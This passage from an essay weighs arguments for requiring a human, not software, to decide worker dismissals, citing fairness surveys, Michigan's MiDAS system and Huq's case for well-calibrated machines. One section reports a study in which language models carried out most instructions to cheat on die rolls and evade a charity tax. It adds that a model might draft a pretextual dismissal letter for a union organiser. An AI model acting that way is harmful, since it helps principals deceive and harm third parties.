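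That works for facts an employer can list, but less well for a reasonable accommodation, because the relevant facts often emerge only when the employer and the worker talk. The worker may know of a vacant desk job, or her doctor may think two weeks' leave will be enough. The argument from unforeseen facts is therefore strong where the law or ordinary fairness calls for an open-ended judgment, but weak where a rule allows no exceptions. If the law forbids driving without a valid licence, a driver whose licence has expired may not drive, no matter why it expired, though the reason may still affect whether he should lose his job.

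### A hearing before someone who can change the result

A worker about to lose her job has an interest in giving her side, but doing so is pointless unless the listener can change the result. If software decides, she has nobody to persuade. She should therefore be able to speak to a person with the authority to stop the dismissal before it takes effect. Diallo's managers listened to him but couldn't stop the lockout, so he was no better off than if they had refused to listen.

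This argument is weaker than it used to be, because software can now process a worker's explanation. An employer could invite the worker to type her reasons into a form, have a language model assess them, and cancel the dismissal if the model rates them as convincing. The model's assessment might well be more thorough than that of a manager with 200 files.

People seem to find an algorithm's assessment less fair than a manager's, even when employees can explain their results. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, described a performance review to 197 students. In the review, employees recorded a video about their achievements and challenges to put their figures in context. Students rated the process 4.35 out of 7 for fairness when a manager assessed the data and video, and 3.87 when an algorithm did. The study had no version without the video, so it can't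 show whether the chance to explain made the process seem any fairer.

A better reply is that a manager, unlike a model, has something at stake and must defend a decision to reject the worker's explanation. This argument is more about having someone accountable for the result than about the worker being heard.

### Someone who answers for the dismissal

The argument from answerability has three premises:

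1. Somebody should be able to justify a dismissal and take the blame if it was wrong.
2. Software can't take the blame.
3. People behave worse when they can get what they want without taking responsibility for it.

Supporters of the requirement conclude that a named person should make each decision. An employer might object that the company is answerable whoever decides. A court can order the company to pay without identifying a guilty manager, so it already has a financial reason to avoid wrongful dismissals. But many dismissed workers never sue, which weakens that incentive, and experiments on delegation support one premise of the supporters' argument.

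In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed people ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so anyone could earn more by lying. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves, and the rest delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
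|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, participants had to give an instruction such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". With the dial, they only had to ask for profit, and the machine worked out the lie. Similarly, an employer that writes "dismiss anyone who takes maternity leave" knows what it is doing, but if it tells the software to keep whoever is likely to produce the most, it may get much the same list of dismissals without anyone having written an unlawful instruction.

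Managers may also refuse orders. In later studies by Köbis and colleagues, participants wrote instructions to human and machine agents for the die rolls and for a task in which they could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross. The human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% to 95%. If a company wants to dismiss a union organiser on a pretext, a manager may therefore refuse in a case where a model would have drafted the dismissal letter.

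This evidence has limits. The human agents had no boss and no job to lose, unlike a manager who defies a director. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and they complied much less with requests to cheat when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. Participants also asked humans to cheat in the die-roll task about as often as they asked machines. A director who tells managers to "lose the bottom 15%" also sets a goal and leaves others to carry it out. Requiring those managers to decide each case helps only if they feel free to refuse.

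### Treating the worker as more than a number

Someone who is dismissed can lose her home or her right to stay in the country. If no person considers her case, her employer treats her as one item in a batch, and it arguably owes her more than that even when the software is right. On this view, she deserves a person's attention regardless of how human review affects the error rate.

Workers seem to care who decides. Newman and colleagues told 199 people that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Participants rated the process 4.92 out of 7 for fairness when managers made the choice and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude.

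The difference was much smaller among people with something closer to a real stake. The researchers asked 1,654 employees of a university about a possible new process for promotions, layoffs and pay. The employees rated a human resources team 3.52 and an algorithm 3.35. Their ratings depended more on what the process took into account. They gave 3.58 to a process that considered qualities such as leadership and potential, and 3.30 to one that used figures such as hours worked. An employer that wants to seem fair might therefore gain more by changing what it measures than by changing who makes the decision.

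In a study about bonuses, participants saw little difference between a process run by an algorithm alone and one in which the human resources team could adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10%. They thought better of a process in which people decided first and could consult the algorithm if they wished. This supports requiring a human to make the decision rather than only allowing one to adjust it, though the study involved only 189 people and hypothetical bonuses.

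Attitudes may change as automated management becomes familiar. Participants in the layoff study rated the algorithm's process much less typical than the managers', and people who found a process typical tended to find it fair. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the public may eventually call for AI to make government decisions. The 2025 Minecraft experiment already differs from the older results. According to its title, AI-managed workers tolerated lower pay "without demotivation".

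Huq adds that an impersonal process can spare people humiliation. He mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Some workers might also prefer an email to a meeting with a manager who dislikes them. Yet an employer can spare a worker that meeting and still have someone consider the case. Surveys also can't settle whether employers owe workers respect. They can only show whether workers notice its absence, and workers might not notice it if a friendly manager never opened their file.

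### One error in thousands of cases

Software repeats the same mistake wherever the same facts occur, whereas managers make different ones, so a single software fault can harm thousands of people before anyone notices. If a person has to approve each action, somebody may notice the fault after the first few.

The clearest example concerns benefit claimants, not employees. In 2013 the US state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for handling unemployment claims. Over about two years it flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and roughly 85% of those flags were wrong, according to Huq's Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. The agency's revenue from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, which gave it little reason to look for faults in the system.

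Even inattentive reviewers can catch an error that the software repeats, if enough of them review cases. If each case's reviewer has a 5% chance of spotting the error, the chance that at least one spots it in 100 cases is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. This assumes that the reviewers don't tend to miss it for the same reason. Detection also helps only if the employer stops the software when a reviewer complains.

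Huq isn't impressed by Michigan's human staff, because about 44% of the fraud findings they made with MiDAS were still false, which he compares to flipping a coin. But that comparison may understate how much they helped. Of the 40,195 tags, about 6,000 were correct and 34,000 were false. If reviewers had started with those tags and upheld all the correct ones, and 44% of their findings were still false, only about 4,700 false findings would have remained. The reviewers may have seen easier claims, so the true improvement could be smaller.

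More seriously, the employer can find a fault this large without a reviewer for every case. Someone who investigated 50 tags before the launch should have found about 42 false ones, and correcting the software once would have protected everybody. The argument from repeated errors mostly supports testing, with human review as a backup.

### Biased and inconsistent managers

Requiring a human decision could make discipline less fair, because similar workers might not receive similar treatment. Managers have favourites and prejudices, and may be harsher on a bad day, whereas a fixed program returns the same output for the same data.

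Research since the 1950s gives this objection some support. Newman and colleagues cite many studies in which simple statistical models predicted outcomes such as parole violations better than experts did. Huq notes that after the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew, almost doubling in some places.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that human flaws don't make automation a good substitute. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, and that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. This seems right when the question is whether a bereaved worker deserves another month, but it is less persuasive when the question is whether she was late.

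An employer could also limit the harm a biased manager can do by letting managers cancel proposed dismissals but not add new ones. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 men and 100 women, and a biased manager spares 60 of the men and 30 of the women. No one is worse off than if the software had decided alone, but 70 women lose their jobs compared with 40 men. The law may well treat that as discrimination, and the women would be right to object. The employer should therefore compare whom each manager spares, even though managers can only use this power to help people.

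### The reviewer who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses accidents involving automated systems to describe a human counterpart. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the technological system rather than the person.

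A manager might receive 200 letters to approve on a Friday afternoon. If one of them unlawfully dismisses a pregnant worker, the company can say that the manager approved it, discipline her and keep the software. The manager then takes the blame for a result she had no real chance to prevent. Ben Green warned about this loss of accountability in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

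This is a strong objection to having a manager approve dismissals she hasn't properly reviewed, but it isn't an argument for dismissing people without human review. The law can keep the employer liable whatever the manager signed, require records of how long she had and what she saw, and protect her if she refuses to sign. An employer that can't give her time to read the files should admit that its dismissals are automated, so that a court can judge them on that basis.

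### The cost of review

Time spent reviewing files could be spent on other work. Huq cites the judge Henry Friendly, who thought that the cost of an extra safeguard eventually outweighs its benefit. In the false timesheet example, careful review took 205 extra hours and saved the jobs of 119 more innocent workers. At $50 an hour, that is about $86 per job. If careful review had saved only five more jobs, the cost would have been $2,050 per job, which still seems small compared with the harm of losing a job by mistake.

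Cost is a poor objection to having a person review dismissals, but a better one to having a person review every shift allocation or late-arrival notice. There may be hundreds of these for each dismissal, and each does far less harm.

### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq accepts that many automated systems are bad, but thinks people should have a right to a better machine rather than to a human decision-maker.

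1. A right to a human decision needs a benefit that people can't get in some better way.
2. Human review of a good tool often adds more errors than it removes.
3. Appeals favour people with money and education, and some people whom the tool judged correctly will win.
4. Improving the tool helps everyone it judges, including those who never complain.

Huq concludes that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a tool that doesn't rely on flawed data, meets the industry's common standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning of calibration, in which events forecast with 80% probability happen 80% of the time. In Psyche, he proposes that mandatory audits or an ombudsman enforce the right, and that designers justify their choices against the best available technology.

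His article covers government decisions and explicitly excludes private ones. Much of it also applies to employers, but an employer may profit from a harsh tool and doesn't answer to voters, so voluntary audits would be a weak substitute for the ones he proposes.

Huq wouldn't use machines for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments, and he would abandon machine evaluation of employees if no good measure tracks their performance. The first limit would leave most dismissals for misconduct to people, because deciding whether a worker had a decent excuse, or whether dismissal is too harsh for a first offence, is a moral judgment. Huq's case is strongest for layoffs based on measured output, but Houston's experience with teachers shows that even then it can be hard to agree on a measure.

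Even a well-calibrated tool would be wrong about some people. Huq points out that an error isn't automatically an injustice, since criminal trials also convict some innocent defendants. But a criminal court hears the defendant before it convicts her, so the comparison gives some support to the hearing that Huq considers unnecessary.

### Appeals, audits and limits on measurement

Giving workers a right to contest a dismissal afterwards is cheaper than having a person review every case. But like the delivery riders' right to object, it helps only those who use it, and some groups use it more than others. If software wrongly dismisses 100 workers at each of two warehouses, and 60 appeal at the unionized warehouse but only 10 at the other, at least 40 wrongful dismissals stand at the first and 90 at the second.

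Audits protect workers who don't complain, because the auditor chooses which cases to review. They are good at detecting patterns, such as a tool that flags older workers twice as often as younger ones. They can do little for a single worker with unusual circumstances, such as her father's death, because one case doesn't form a pattern.

Limiting what an employer may measure or use can prevent some mistakes. If the employer excludes weeks of protected leave from its productivity scores, nobody has to notice later that a low score reflects an absence. But limits can also remove useful evidence. A ban on recording pauses would have prevented the warehouse worker's score of 82, but there would also have been no log that might show when her scanner broke.

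These measures solve different problems, so an employer could reasonably use all three alongside a human decision. The reasons for requiring a human differ in how early in the process one must be involved, and in how strong the reasons would remain if the software improved.

| Reason for a human | Must she decide before the action? | Would more accurate software weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen facts | Yes, if a later reversal can't repair the harm | Only if the software also obtained the missing facts |
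| Being heard | Preferably, but a prompt appeal on full pay might do | Not much |
| Answerability | Yes, because an appeal can't stop an improper order in advance | No |
| Respect | Yes | No |
| Repeated errors | No, if audits and appeals reveal the fault quickly | Yes |

More accurate software would also strengthen some of the objections to requiring a human decision-maker. If only one flag in 1,000 were wrong, a manager who reviewed ten a week would see a mistake about once every two years. She would probably stop checking for mistakes, and would be blamed for the one she missed. Supporters of the requirement would then have to rely mostly on answerability and respect, and say how much expense and delay those are worth.

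Today, the case for requiring a person to decide before a dismissal takes effect seems stronger than the case against it. Employers still have incomplete information about their workers, lost wages and visas are hard to restore, and human review is fairly cheap.

### Warnings, suspensions and other reversible actions

That reasoning doesn't apply to everything an employer does that disadvantages a worker. If software mistakenly moves her to a less popular shift and a supervisor moves her back that afternoon, she has lost very little, and a quick way to object is probably enough.

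An action that can be reversed may still do lasting harm. Suppose the timesheet software automatically suspends everyone it flags for three days without pay, at $150 a day. The 198 innocent workers lose $89,100 between them, and some may miss their rent even if the employer repays them a month later. If the software suspends them on full pay instead, the employer bears most of the cost of its mistakes and has a reason to investigate quickly. An automatic suspension on full pay is therefore much easier to defend, particularly where waiting would put someone in danger.

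One warning does little harm, but several can add up to a dismissal, as six could at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse. If each automatic warning has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the six is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. By the time the sixth arrives, the scanner records from the first may be gone and nobody may remember that day. An employer could let software issue warnings but count each one towards dismissal only if a person confirmed it within, say, two weeks.
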